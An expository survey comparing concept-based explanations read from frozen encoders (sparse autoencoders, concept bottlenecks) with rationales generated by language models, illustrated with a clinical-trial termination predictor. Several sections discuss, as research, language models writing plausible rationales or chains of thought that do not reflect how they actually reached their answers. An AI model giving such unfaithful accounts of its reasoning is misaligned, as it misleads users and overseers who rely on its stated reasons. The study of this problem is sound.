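# Faithfulness of explanations read from frozen encoders and of generated rationales

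## The two kinds of explanation and what faithfulness means

An explanation of a model's decision describes, in terms a person can follow, how the model got from a particular input to a particular output. Neural networks need such explanations because they compute with millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers produce them in two main ways. They can take a trained network, pick out quantities inside it that have a recognisable meaning, and compute the decision as a simple sum of those quantities. Or they can have a language model write its reasons in ordinary sentences along with its answer. Either kind of explanation may read well without matching the computation that produced the decision. That match is usually called faithfulness.

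Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, set up one system of each kind to predict whether a clinical trial will run to completion or stop early. Both systems use only the trial's protocol, a long document that the sponsor registers before the trial begins. It states who may take part, what treatment they will receive and what the investigators will measure. Trials that stop early mostly do so for operational reasons such as poor enrolment, and less often because the treatment fails or proves unsafe. System A passes the protocol through a frozen encoder and a linear readout, then lists the features that contributed most to the prediction. System B asks a language model for a prediction and the reasons for it.

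### System A: a frozen encoder and a readout

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list from the previous layer's output, adding information from the surrounding text. These numbers are the model's activations, and they change with the text. Training sets the model's weights, which determine how each layer computes its activations and stay the same from one text to the next.

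An encoder is a network that people use for its activations. It takes in a text or an image and outputs numbers that serve as input to something else. Some networks suit this role by design. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, describe how BERT, a Google model that reads the context on both sides of a word, gave good representations of sentences for tasks such as classification, while GPT-type models were better at producing text. But a model that produces text also computes activations. To score the candidates for the next token, it first summarises the preceding text, and only in its last step does it convert that summary into scores over its vocabulary. The network without that last step, or cut off some layers earlier, is an encoder.

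Shen does this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with eight billion weights. System A feeds it the first 512 tokens of a protocol and takes the activations at the nineteenth layer, which are 4,096 numbers for each token. The model generates no text, and it is frozen, meaning its weights stay the same throughout the task. Fine-tuning would instead train the model further on examples of the task, changing its weights and therefore what its activations represent.

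A feature is a number computed from the activations. The 4,096 raw numbers are features, but they seldom correspond to anything a person can name. Shen therefore rewrites them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. A language model proposed names for 11,082 of these entries. Shen kept the 1,772 names that passed a check in which a language model, shown only the name, had to pick out the passages where the feature was active. A concept is a feature with a name or description that people can read.

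That leaves the readout, the small part that turns features into a decision, and the only part of the predictor that Shen fitted to the outcomes of 6,000 past trials. It records a 1 for each concept present anywhere in the protocol and a 0 for each one absent, and computes

log-odds of termination = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where the z's are the ones and zeros, the w's are fitted weights and b is a constant. Fitting left 162 concepts with a weight other than zero. Since the log-odds are a sum, each concept that is present multiplies the odds of termination by a fixed factor, e to the power of its weight. For one protocol, a study of rectal cancer, the explanation runs as follows.

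| Concept | Factor on the odds of termination | Passage where it is most active |
|---|---|---|
| prior treatment or procedure with a specific time window | × 1.25 | chemotherapy before surgery |
| specific tumor stage or grade criteria | × 1.25 | stage II and III rectal cancer |
| mentions specific drug names or drug classes | × 0.65 | chemotherapy before surgery |
| severe or advanced disease severity criteria | × 0.70 | stage II and III rectal cancer |
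| listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites | × 0.78 | limited legal capacity |
| the other 30 concepts present, combined | × 1.92 | |

The constant b is zero here, so the odds are the product of the factors, 1.06, which is a probability of 0.52. System A predicts termination, and the trial did stop early. Oddly, the sentences about chemotherapy and the stage of the cancer each count towards termination under one concept and towards completion under another. The five named factors multiply to about 0.55, which alone would put the probability of termination near 0.36. The combined factor of thirty concepts that the explanation does not name raises it above 0.5.

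### System B: a generator and its rationale

System B needs no readout because the language model (the generator) writes both the answer and the reasons. Shen prompts the model for one or two sentences of reasoning, then up to five pieces of evidence, and finally a probability of termination and a verdict. Each piece of evidence includes a factual claim, a phrase copied from the protocol and the direction in which the evidence points. Shen ran this prompt with two models, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra. In another experiment on the rectal-cancer protocol, deepseek-v4-flash reasoned in an unaided draft that observational studies usually complete, and answered "complete".

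Such reasons are called rationales, and they take two forms. An extractive rationale is a part of the input, marked or quoted as the reason for the decision. A free-text rationale gives the reasons in the generator's own words. Shen prompts for both. Extractive rationales are concise, but Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, observe that they may leave out steps of the reasoning, such as how one part of the evidence relates to another. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, illustrate this with a question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. The right answer is "have fun", but no selection of words from the question supplies the missing step, that a hamburger with friends usually means a good time. The draft on the rectal-cancer trial also relies on a step missing from its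 input. A quotation from the protocol can show that the study is observational, but the protocol does not contain the general claim that such studies usually complete.

A free-text rationale can come about in three ways, and they differ in how tightly they bind the reasons to the answer.

The tightest arrangement is a pipeline in which one model writes reasons from the input and a second model computes the answer from those reasons alone. Whatever the second model relied on must therefore be in the text. The drawback is that reasons people find good often make little sense without the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave answering models human-written reasons with and without the question. On a set of commonsense questions with five options each, accuracy was 81% with the question and 69% without it. On a set of sentence pairs whose annotators were told to write self-contained reasons,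 the gap was only about one percentage point. They also point out that the first model must implicitly choose an answer before it can justify one, and that step is hidden.

More commonly, one model produces the answer and the reasons together, as in System B. If the reasons come first, they form a chain of thought that the answer can depend on. But the answer may not depend on them, because the model still has the protocol as input and can answer from it directly. Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that a large model trained both to answer and to imitate human reasons could learn to do each well without using the same information for both, so its rationales can't be assumed faithful without further tests.

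In the loosest arrangement, a model writes the reasons after the decision, and sometimes a different model made that decision. The design links the text to the decision only by including the decision in the writing model's input.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define two properties that people tend to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process by which the model reached its prediction. They worry about the practical effects of confusing the two. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, will probably assume that the explanation gives the model's real grounds. If it doesn't, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

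"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical system whose explanations are plausible but unfaithful. The system highlights words in a text to explain its answer, choosing random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, because they would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights. The highlights are nevertheless unrelated to how the system reaches its answers, so an explanation can help users and still misdescribe the model.

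The table above includes the reverse case. System A multiplied the odds by 0.78 for "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites", and it located that concept most strongly in a phrase about limited legal capacity. No trial specialist would find this convincing, though the concept may also be active elsewhere in the protocol, where it would make more sense. The line is still a correct report of what the readout did, because 0.78 is exactly the factor that entered the product. Without it, the odds would have been more than a quarter higher.

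*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) treats whether an internal quantity is correctly named as the second half of faithfulness. In their terms, an explanation is causally faithful if it correctly describes the role that an internal quantity played in the output. It is semantically faithful if the human description of that quantity is also accurate and the described quantities account for enough of the prediction. The line about legal capacity is causally faithful, at least for the readout, but its semantic faithfulness looks doubtful.

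Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness because researchers can ask people to judge it. Nobody can collect a set of correct explanations to train or test against because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, if people understood the model well enough to mark its explanations right or wrong, they would not need the explanations. Passages that human experts mark as important are not a substitute, because they show what a person would rely on, and a model may rely on something else, particularly when it is wrong.

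Researchers therefore test for consequences that a faithful explanation ought to have, and each test relies on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg find three such assumptions in the literature, none of which they endorse. The first is that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way. The second is that a model that gives similar answers to similar inputs reasons similarly about them. The third is that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other, which lets researchers delete the words an explanation cites and use the change in the prediction to measure those words' importance. The first assumption seems especially hard to defend. Madsen and colleagues cite work in which models of indistinguishable accuracy yield contradictory explanations for the same input.

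Such tests are better at showing that an explanation is unfaithful than at showing that it is faithful, because one counterexample is enough to show unfaithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, because any explanation shorter than the computation leaves something out. They would rather have researchers measure how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or region of inputs, and decide whether that is enough for the purpose.

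### Faithful to which system?

Anyone can check the sum that System A's readout computes, so an explanation of that step can be compared with the actual computation. But the readout is only the last step, and earlier work on extractive rationales has a similar limit. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) train one model on the full text and use it only to score the importance of each word. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words, and a separate classifier sees only those words. The kept words are a faithful explanation of the classifier's decision in the sense that no other text could have influenced it. They need not explain the scoring model, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the importance scores can come from an unfaithful method.

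Even for the classifier, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that the component that selects the words could make the decision itself and encode it in the selection, for instance by highlighting the start of the text for one class and the end for another. They tested whether another model could predict the decision from the positions of the highlights alone. It was right 35% of the time for the method of Jain and colleagues on news articles in four classes, where chance is 25%, and 69% of the time for an older method on film reviews, where chance is 50%. Jacovi and Goldberg grant that this does not prove the classifiers used the positions, but nothing in the design prevents them from doing so.

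System A has a similar structure. A network with eight billion weights reads the protocol and determines which concepts are present, and then a sum converts them into a probability. The factors describe the sum exactly, but they don't explain how the network registered a cancer subtype in a phrase about legal capacity.

They also have no bearing on System B, which is a different network. On the rectal-cancer protocol, System A predicted termination and the draft from deepseek-v4-flash predicted completion, so the two explanations support opposite answers. System A's list also does not show what Llama would have written if asked whether the trial would finish, because the readout replaces the part of the model that generates text.

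When Shen compares the two kinds of explanation, each is tested against its own system's prediction. The passages that the explanation cites are removed from the protocol, and the same system predicts again. "More faithful" therefore means more faithful to the system that made the prediction. A hospital that relies on GPT-5.6-terra's forecasts learns nothing about them from an excellent explanation of System A. That explanation is useful to the hospital only if it is willing to switch to System A's forecasts as well.

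Researchers disagree about what this means for finding faithful explanations. Some favour reading named features from a frozen encoder and computing the decision openly from them, so that the explanation is a step in the computation. Others favour generated rationales. They start from the predictors people actually consult and hold that many reasons need sentences, so they want to get the generator to write those reasons and to measure how closely they track its answers. Madsen and colleagues hold that neither features found after training nor a chain of thought is guaranteed to be faithful. They propose training the model to compute its answers through the concepts that will explain them, preferably from the start, though they allow that fine-tuning can do this with weaker guarantees.

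## The case for features read from a frozen encoder

Supporters of reading features from a frozen encoder base their case on the fact that, if a system computes its decision by adding up named features, a list of the terms in the sum is the computation. Each term is the exact number the readout added, whereas an input attribution, which scores each part of an input by its estimated influence on the output, may be inaccurate. Nothing else enters the sum, so a complete list of terms includes everything the readout used.

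The argument needs an additive readout and features whose names fit them. The readout is the easier part.

### What an additive readout guarantees

A readout that predicts a probability p can't simply add contributions to it, because p has to stay between 0 and 1. Logistic regression, the method behind System A's readout, adds them on another scale. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3. The logarithm of the odds can take any value, so it can equal System A's sum, b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, in which the constant b is called the intercept. Taking the exponential of both sides turns the sum into a product:

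p/(1 − p) = e^b × e^(w₁z₁) × e^(w₂z₂) × …

An absent concept multiplies the odds by e⁰, which is 1, so it leaves them unchanged. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. Here is an invented readout that uses three concepts to predict whether a trial will stop early, applied to a protocol that contains two of them.

| Part of the sum | Weight | Present? | Added to the log-odds | Factor on the odds |
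|---|---|---|---|---|
| intercept | −0.5 | | −0.5 | 0.61 |
| earlier treatment within a time window | 1.2 | yes | +1.2 | 3.32 |
| named drug | −0.4 | yes | −0.4 | 0.67 |
| tumour stage | 0.7 | no | 0 | 1 |
| total | | | 0.3 | 1.35 |

Log-odds of 0.3 correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.3), or 0.574. Multiplying the factors gives odds of 1.35, and 1.35/2.35 is also 0.574. Changing the value for earlier treatment from 1 to 0 in the readout would lower the log-odds to −0.9 and the probability to 0.289. Anyone who has the weights can work this out by hand. Deleting the sentence about earlier treatment from the protocol could give a different result, because the encoder might then compute other features differently too.

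The factor of 3.32 is the same for every protocol, but its effect on the probability depends on the protocol's starting log-odds. In a protocol with log-odds of 3, removing the same concept would lower the probability from 0.953 to 0.858, a much smaller drop than the one above. It is therefore safer to report the terms as factors on the odds than as percentage points.

A list of the concepts present is also an implicit comparison with a protocol that has none, which in the example would have a probability of 0.378. Tumour stage is absent in the example, so the list omits it, although its presence would have doubled the odds and raised the probability to 0.731. A reader who wants to know why the probability isn't higher needs to see the absent concepts too.

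The readout is additive, which limits what it can express. Suppose earlier treatment and a late tumour stage did not raise the risk of early termination separately, but made it likely when they occurred together. Separate weights for the two features could not represent this. The readout can use the combination only if the encoder supplies a feature for it, which it sometimes does. For example, one concept Shen found in the rectal-cancer protocol covers the use of an anticancer drug alongside or in sequence with radiotherapy.

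This restriction gives readers one set of weights for every case, which they can inspect before the system makes any predictions. In Shen's readout for trial completion, the largest weight belongs to "mentions specific drug names or drug classes", which multiplies the odds of termination by 0.65 and is present in 78% of test protocols. The concept that raises the odds of termination most is "time intervals after procedures or events", which multiplies them by 1.34. A trial specialist who finds these weights odd can object to the whole model at once. A free-text rationale covers only one case, and the generator may reason differently about the next.

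### How a sparse autoencoder finds nameable features

The individual numbers in an activation, often called neurons, seldom have a single meaning. The usual explanation is that a network represents many more concepts than a layer has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a direction, a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many concepts. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, draw on a related idea, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that many concepts are approximately linear functions of a model's activations.

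A toy layer with two neurons and three concepts shows why single neurons are hard to interpret. Let the directions for "cancer", "drug" and "time window" be (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6) and (−1, 0). A text about cancer at strength 2 has the activation (1.2, 1.6), and a text about a drug at strength 1.5 has the activation (1.2, −0.9). The first neuron has the value 1.2 for both texts, so nobody could name it by looking at the texts where it is active.

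A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, separates the concepts in three steps.

1. It encodes the activation by comparing it with every direction in its dictionary. For the cancer text, multiplying matching numbers and adding the products gives 2.0 for "cancer", 0 for "drug" and −1.2 for "time window".
2. It keeps only a few active features. Negative values become zero, which leaves "cancer" at 2.0 and nothing else. Many SAEs also discard all but the largest values.
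3. It reconstructs the activation by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Here 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (1.2, 1.6).

In a real SAE, the directions have to be learned. Training adjusts them so that the reconstructions come close to the original activations with only a few features active. It uses no labels or list of concepts, so the features have to be named afterwards.

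Concepts don't always separate cleanly. If a text in the toy layer mentions cancer at strength 2 and a time window at strength 1, the activation is (0.2, 1.6). Encoding it gives 1.4 for "cancer" and 0 for "time window", because the two directions partly cancel. Sparsity helps because this happens only when several concepts are active together. A layer with thousands of neurons also has far more room for directions that barely overlap.

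Shen checked whether the SAE was needed by repeating the procedure with neurons and with a dictionary of random directions. Experts had marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy, in the eligibility criteria of clinical trials. For each attribute, Shen chose the one feature that detected it best and scored that feature on other trials, using a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. SAE features detected 58 attributes reasonably well, compared with 19 for random directions and 5 for neurons. A language model also confirmed the names of 46% of the SAE features in the readout, compared with 25% for neurons. Neurons were therefore harder to name than SAE features, but these results don't establish that crowding is the cause.

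### From 65,536 features to 162 weights

Shen uses an existing SAE that the interpretability company Goodfire published for the layer of Llama that System A reads. It has 65,536 features, or sixteen for every neuron. For each token, Shen keeps the 24 most active features. A feature counts as present in a protocol if it is among those 24 for at least one token.

The names came from 20,000 passages of eligibility criteria. Shen ignored features that were active on fewer than 30 passages or on more than a quarter of them, since very rare features provide too few examples and very common ones distinguish little. Naming and checking the rest left System A's 1,772 concepts, and a further pass set aside 172 that reflected the registry's formatting rather than clinical content. Logistic regression then fitted weights for the remaining 1,600 on the 6,000 past trials, with a penalty on the total size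 of the weights that pushes most of them to exactly zero. This left 162 concepts with nonzero weights.

The best thing about the design is probably that Shen chose and named the concepts for trial completion without using any outcomes, and that neither Llama nor the SAE changed afterwards. Everything the system learned from the 6,000 outcomes is therefore in the 162 weights and the cut-off for predicting termination. A reader can look all of these up, and any silly association the system picked up from the outcomes would have to be among them.

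The same arithmetic works when the prediction is a number. Shen fitted a second readout to the logarithm of a trial's enrolment, so that each concept multiplies the predicted number of participants. For a trial of fluid treatment in septic shock, the baseline is 185 participants and the calculation is

185 × 1.15 × 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.91 × 0.97 ≈ 99.6

The factor of 1.15 belongs to a concept about quantitative thresholds or measurement methods. The 0.78 belongs to "feasibility study design with no formal statistical assumptions" and the 0.80 to "trials labelled feasibility or pilot", and both concepts point to the same title. Together they lower the estimate by 38%, and a reader may well take them for two separate reasons. Shen kept near-duplicates like these, which make up about 15% of the names. Each factor is exact, but the way the readout splits the effect between two versions of one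 idea depends partly on chance in the fitting.

The last factor, 0.97, combines 19 concepts that the explanation doesn't list. On trial completion, the five concepts that an explanation lists account for an average of 38% of the total weight of the concepts present. Shen could have used each feature's strength instead of a 1 or a 0. That readout was more accurate and its sum was just as exact, but its five largest contributions made up only 2–3% of a prediction. A readable explanation needs a sum that is concentrated in a few terms as well as exact, and Shen gave up some accuracy to concentrate it.

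Shen built this readout mainly to supply evidence to prompted language models, whose forecasts improved when they received it. The readout also makes predictions on its own. In deletion tests, its explanations did better than the language models' rationales on trial completion, but not on sample size.

### Concept bottlenecks and their price

Shen's system belongs to a family of models that researchers developed mostly for images. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the family in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, though they cite similar models from as early as 2009. A concept bottleneck model has a function g that turns an input x into a list of concepts and a function f that turns the concepts into a decision. The model computes f(g(x)), so the input can affect the decision only through the concepts. One of the paper's models graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical measurements,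 such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. Another identified 200 species of birds from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

A radiologist who realises that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that one value, and f will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues caution that this shows how the model's answer depends on the concept, not how the disease does. Swelling may predict arthritis well even if making a knee swell would never cause arthritis. The same caution applies to Shen's factors, which record associations among registered trials. Adding a drug's name to a protocol would lower the predicted odds of termination, but it wouldn't help the trial recruit patients.

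If the model also had a direct route from the input to the decision, correcting the bone spur measurement wouldn't be a clean test, because the same information could still reach the decision directly. Even without such a route, a bottleneck doesn't guarantee an additive explanation. Koh and colleagues used a linear f for birds but a small three-layer network for the x-rays. The x-ray grade depended only on the ten measurements, but it wasn't a sum of separate terms, one for each measurement.

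They also fine-tuned existing image networks on images with labels for every concept, instead of keeping the encoders frozen. They did this because a concept can't enter the sum if the encoder doesn't represent it in a readable form. When they trained linear probes to find the same concepts in ordinary networks that had learned only the final task, the probes got 9.3% of the bird attributes wrong, against 3.4% for the bottleneck. But telling bird species apart doesn't require a network to represent much else, so supporters of frozen encoders can hope for more from networks with much broader training.

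*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes how to add a concept bottleneck to a trained network. Researchers can derive a vector for each concept from examples or from a written description. Projecting the network's output onto these vectors gives one number per concept, and an interpretable readout turns the numbers into a decision. If the list of concepts is too short for the task, researchers can add a second predictor that uses the network's output directly to correct for what the concepts miss.

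This residual predictor undermines the argument for exactness because it adds an unnamed term to the sum. Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, retrained this model for comparison with their own and found that the residual accounted for 35–79% of the margin behind its decisions. An accurate explanation of such a model would have to report that share as unexplained.

Labelling concepts by hand was the other obstacle, and CLIP offered a way to avoid it. CLIP is a pair of encoders from OpenAI, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. An embedding is a single list of numbers that represents the whole picture or text. Comparing a picture's embedding with the embedding of "bone spur" therefore gives the picture a score for that concept. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses such scores in place of human labels. It fits a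 projection from another network's activations so that each output rises and falls with the scores for one concept, which means the concept names can be only as reliable as CLIP's scores.

Bhalla and colleagues applied the idea to CLIP's own image embeddings without any further training. Their vocabulary consists of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in image captions. For each image, an optimiser looks for a small set of coefficients, none of them negative, such that

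image embedding ≈ c₁ × embedding of word 1 + c₂ × embedding of word 2 + …

They recommend about 10 to 30 words per image. Ruling out negative coefficients keeps the result readable, since it's hard to say what the opposite of "tiger" would be. On a standard collection of small photographs, the method revealed that "woman" and "swimwear" occurred together, because many of the women were wearing swimwear.

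Such a decomposition exists only if images contain few concepts, CLIP ignores non-conceptual details such as lighting, its image and text embeddings line up, and its embeddings are linear in the concepts. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that these conditions hold exactly. To test linearity, they placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and tried to reproduce the combined image's embedding as a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. The best weights were close to one half each, as linearity would suggest. But the cosine similarity between the reproduction and the real embedding was only about 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match in direction. I would call the linearity rough at best, since about two fifths of the embedding's squared length is unaccounted for.

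If the classifier uses the original embedding, the list of words is an approximate account of its input. If it uses the reconstruction instead, its decision can't depend on anything the words fail to capture. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) treats the method of Bhalla and colleagues as mainly a tool for interpretation, since its coefficients aren't used to train a classifier, but Bhalla and colleagues suggest that their sparse version can replace the original embedding.

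Later methods add a classifier. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains an SAE on CLIP's image features, gives each SAE feature the name whose text embedding is closest to its direction, and fits linear classifiers to the named features. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also extracts concepts before naming them, but uses a multimodal language model to propose the names. It rebuilds each image embedding from the selected concepts and trains a linear layer on the result. The score is still a sum with one term for each concept. If the rebuilt embedding is c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … and the linear layer multiplies it by a vector v, the score is c₁(v·d₁) + c₂(v·d₂) + …, plus any constant.

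### An exact sum for medical images

Huang and colleagues wanted a sum with no residual and few enough terms for a doctor to weigh. Their encoder is a frozen DINOv3, an image network trained on natural images without labels. They use the activations of all twelve layers, while most earlier methods use only the last.

DINOv3 divides an image into 196 patches. At each layer, twelve small trained units called slots compete for the patches, which splits the image into regions. A trained gate then assigns each slot a presence between 0 and 1, according to how clearly its region shows the pattern that the slot has learned. This gives 144 features. (Huang and colleagues call them concepts, but they have no names at this stage.) Each feature has a weight for each diagnosis, and the score for a diagnosis is

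score = constant + presence₁ × weight₁ + presence₂ × weight₂ + …

No weight is negative, so a feature can't count against a diagnosis directly. It can only add more to a rival's score.

A sum over 144 features is exact but hard to read, so Huang and colleagues regroup it into four to six axes. Each axis has two poles that favour different groups of diagnoses. The method splits each feature's contribution among the poles in shares that add up to one, so the regrouping can't change the total.

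Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is choosing between benign keratosis, a harmless skin growth, and actinic keratosis, which can become cancerous. One feature has presence 0.9 and weights of 2.0 for benign and 0.5 for actinic, so it adds 1.80 to the benign score and 0.45 to the actinic score, a margin of 1.35 in favour of benign. A second feature has presence 0.5 and weights of 0.4 for benign and 1.6 for actinic, a margin of 0.60 in favour of actinic. The overall margin is 0.75 in favour of benign. If the first feature is assigned wholly to axis A, and the second is split three quarters to axis A and one quarter to axis B, then axis A contributes 1.35 − 0.45 = 0.90 in favour of benign and axis B contributes 0.15 in favour of actinic. The overall margin is still 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75.

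In the real model, one to three axes typically supply 80% of the evidence in favour of the chosen diagnosis, while the ungrouped version needs 15 to 27 features. But any regrouping, even a random one, would be equally exact if its shares added up to one. Huang and colleagues therefore train the axes to be distinct, balanced and similar from one training run to the next. Without the similarity requirement, the worst-matched axis had a correlation of only 0.19 between runs, so two runs could give different explanations even though each was exact for its own model.

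The last step is to name each pole. A medical vision-language model scores images for a fixed list of clinical terms, and each pole is named with the terms that distinguish the images nearest to it from those nearest the opposite pole.

DDxBasis and Shen's system differ in how much is trained on the labels before the sum is computed. In DDxBasis, the slots, gates and weights were trained on the diagnoses. Together they have 4.3 million parameters, compared with 85.7 million in the frozen encoder. The weights can be inspected, but the sum doesn't show why a slot was assigned a particular region or why its gate opened, and some of what the model learned about skin cancer must be in the slots and gates.

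In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) make a similar trade-off with DINOv2, the previous version of the encoder. They train a small network to convert its activations into new features, keep 50 of these and assign five to each class, all with a weight of one. Two species of blackbird share four of their five features, so those terms cancel and the choice between the birds depends on one feature each. For the Brewer's blackbird, that feature is most active on the beak, which ornithologists also use to identify the bird. The explanation is very short, but it leaves out how the trained network computes the features.

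In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) train less. They cluster the activations of patches from endoscopy images and compare each new patch with typical patches of normal and abnormal tissue. A reader can look at the real patch behind each comparison, so nobody has to name it. However, their written rules keep only the strongest comparisons, while the classifier averages over all of them.

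### Where the exact part begins

In all these systems, as in System A, the sum doesn't show how the network computed its features. Huang and colleagues accept this limit. They regard their axes as faithful to the model because the sum is exact, but they don't guarantee that any axis corresponds to a single clinical variable.

An explanation can be exact and its predictions accurate even if its features mean nothing, so neither property shows that a feature's name is right. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) sets up a test that replaces the concept vectors with random directions. Such a bottleneck can predict well because a linear readout can almost always recover any weighted sum of the original activations from the random directions, provided there are at least as many directions as activations. Shen's random dictionary came within two points of the SAE's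 accuracy on trial completion, and every term in its sum was as exact as those in System A.

Training on labelled concepts doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used attribution methods to find the parts of an image behind each concept, and found that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Attribution methods have weaknesses of their own, but the bird data suggest one way this could happen. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so all crows were labelled as having black wings. A network could do well on those labels by recognising the crow first and then reporting the attributes of crows. The sum would still be exact, but the explanation would present black wings as evidence for crow when the network had inferred them from recognising a crow.

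For text, the passage printed beside a concept can mislead in a similar way. In 84% of the lines in Shen's explanations for trial completion, the concept's name and the cited passage share no content words. A passage can express a concept in other words, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But the activation at each token also contains information from earlier in the protocol, so the feature most active on the phrase about limited legal capacity may have been responding to the rectal cancer described before it. Checking this would require tracing the feature back through the SAE and nineteen layers of Llama.

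## The case for generated rationales

Supporters of generated rationales want to explain the language models that people consult, using what those models write. They argue that sentences can express reasons that a list of features can't, and that reading those reasons helps people predict how the model will answer other questions. They also argue that some problems are too hard for the model to solve without writing out the steps.

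### Reasons that need a sentence

Wiegreffe and colleagues give an example from a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The first sentence describes a child laughing on a swing while a dark-haired woman stands behind her, and the second describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The first leaves the second open, because the woman may not be the child's mother. A readout could give weights to "child", "woman" and "family relationship", but weights can't express the reason, which is that one fact doesn't follow from another. An encoder might have a feature for unsupported inferences in general, but a reader still couldn't tell from its name which inference had failed.

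A generated rationale can also set out the intermediate steps of an argument. Suppose a protocol aims to enrol 400 patients in two years at hospitals that together see about 90 eligible patients a year. A rationale can show that only about 180 will be available, so the trial will probably stop early. An additive readout could use that comparison only if the encoder supplied a feature for it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make a similar point about LIME and SHAP, input-attribution methods that approximate a model near one input by a sum of separate effects. Written explanations can describe effects that depend on each other, and users can ask follow-up questions.

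The same freedom lets a generator write things that have no basis in its input or computation. In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) warn that free-text rationales are prone to this because nothing constrains their content. The recruitment arithmetic could be correct even if the generator had predicted termination only because the sponsor was a small company. A rationale can describe a complicated reason faithfully, but showing that it does requires other evidence.

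### From collected reasons to chains of thought

Early systems learned to explain text classifications by imitating reasons that people had written. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues published e-SNLI, which added such reasons to an existing collection of sentence pairs, with about 549,000 pairs for training. Rajani and colleagues followed in 2019 with CoS-E, a much smaller set of reasons for answers to commonsense questions.

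In 2020, Narang and colleagues used T5, Google's text-to-text model, to produce an answer and a reason in a single output. They cautioned that the model might make up a reasonable-sounding explanation. The T5 models that Wiegreffe and colleagues studied wrote the answer first, so the answer couldn't depend on the words of the reason that followed it.

Larger models removed the need for training on human reasons, so people could just ask for an explanation, as Shen's System B does. Researchers also found that models answered better when they wrote a chain of thought first. Lanham, Chen and colleagues described this improvement in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) but considered it unclear whether the written reasoning matched the model's actual reasoning.

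### Why pipelines did worse

A pipeline seems to avoid the problem, since its second model receives only the reasons. To measure how much accuracy is lost this way, Wiegreffe and colleagues trained a T5 model to answer from human-written reasons alone, then gave it reasons from two other sources. One was the first half of a pipeline, which had been trained to write reasons from questions alone. The other was a joint model that wrote answers and reasons together. The table gives the answering model's accuracy.

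| Source of the reasons | Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Questions with three options (CoS-E) | Questions with five options (CoS-E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 85% | 69% |
| Joint model | 91% | 62% | 53% |
| First half of a pipeline | 89% | 53% | 45% |

When the first model in a pipeline picks the wrong answer, it generates a rationale for that answer, and the second model can't correct the error because it isn't given the question. The accuracy gap between the pipeline and the joint model is small on e-SNLI, probably because that dataset has only three possible answers and many examples. The three-option version of CoS-E has 7,610 training questions and nearly as many different answer options, so the model has far fewer examples of each answer to learn from. Accuracy falls further when a rationale makes sense only alongside the question, as the earlier comparison with and without the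 question showed. The pipeline was less accurate than the joint model even though it had twice as many weights.

The joint model's reasons weren't good either. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much each kind of reason changed the accuracy of a model that was also given the question. On the three-option questions, human-written reasons raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, while the joint model's reasons lowered it by 6 points and the pipeline's by 12.

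### Are the answer and the reason connected?

Joint models were more accurate, but nothing in their design ensures that the rationale is connected to the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore devised two tests for this connection.

The robustness equivalence test adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words and tracks when the answers and the rationales break down. If only one of them broke down, the processes that produce them couldn't be closely connected. On the hamburger question, the model kept answering "have fun" and giving a usable rationale up to a noise variance of 15. At 20, it wrote a garbled piece of the question instead of an answer, and its rationale was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across all three-option questions, accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and the rationales were least useful at 20.

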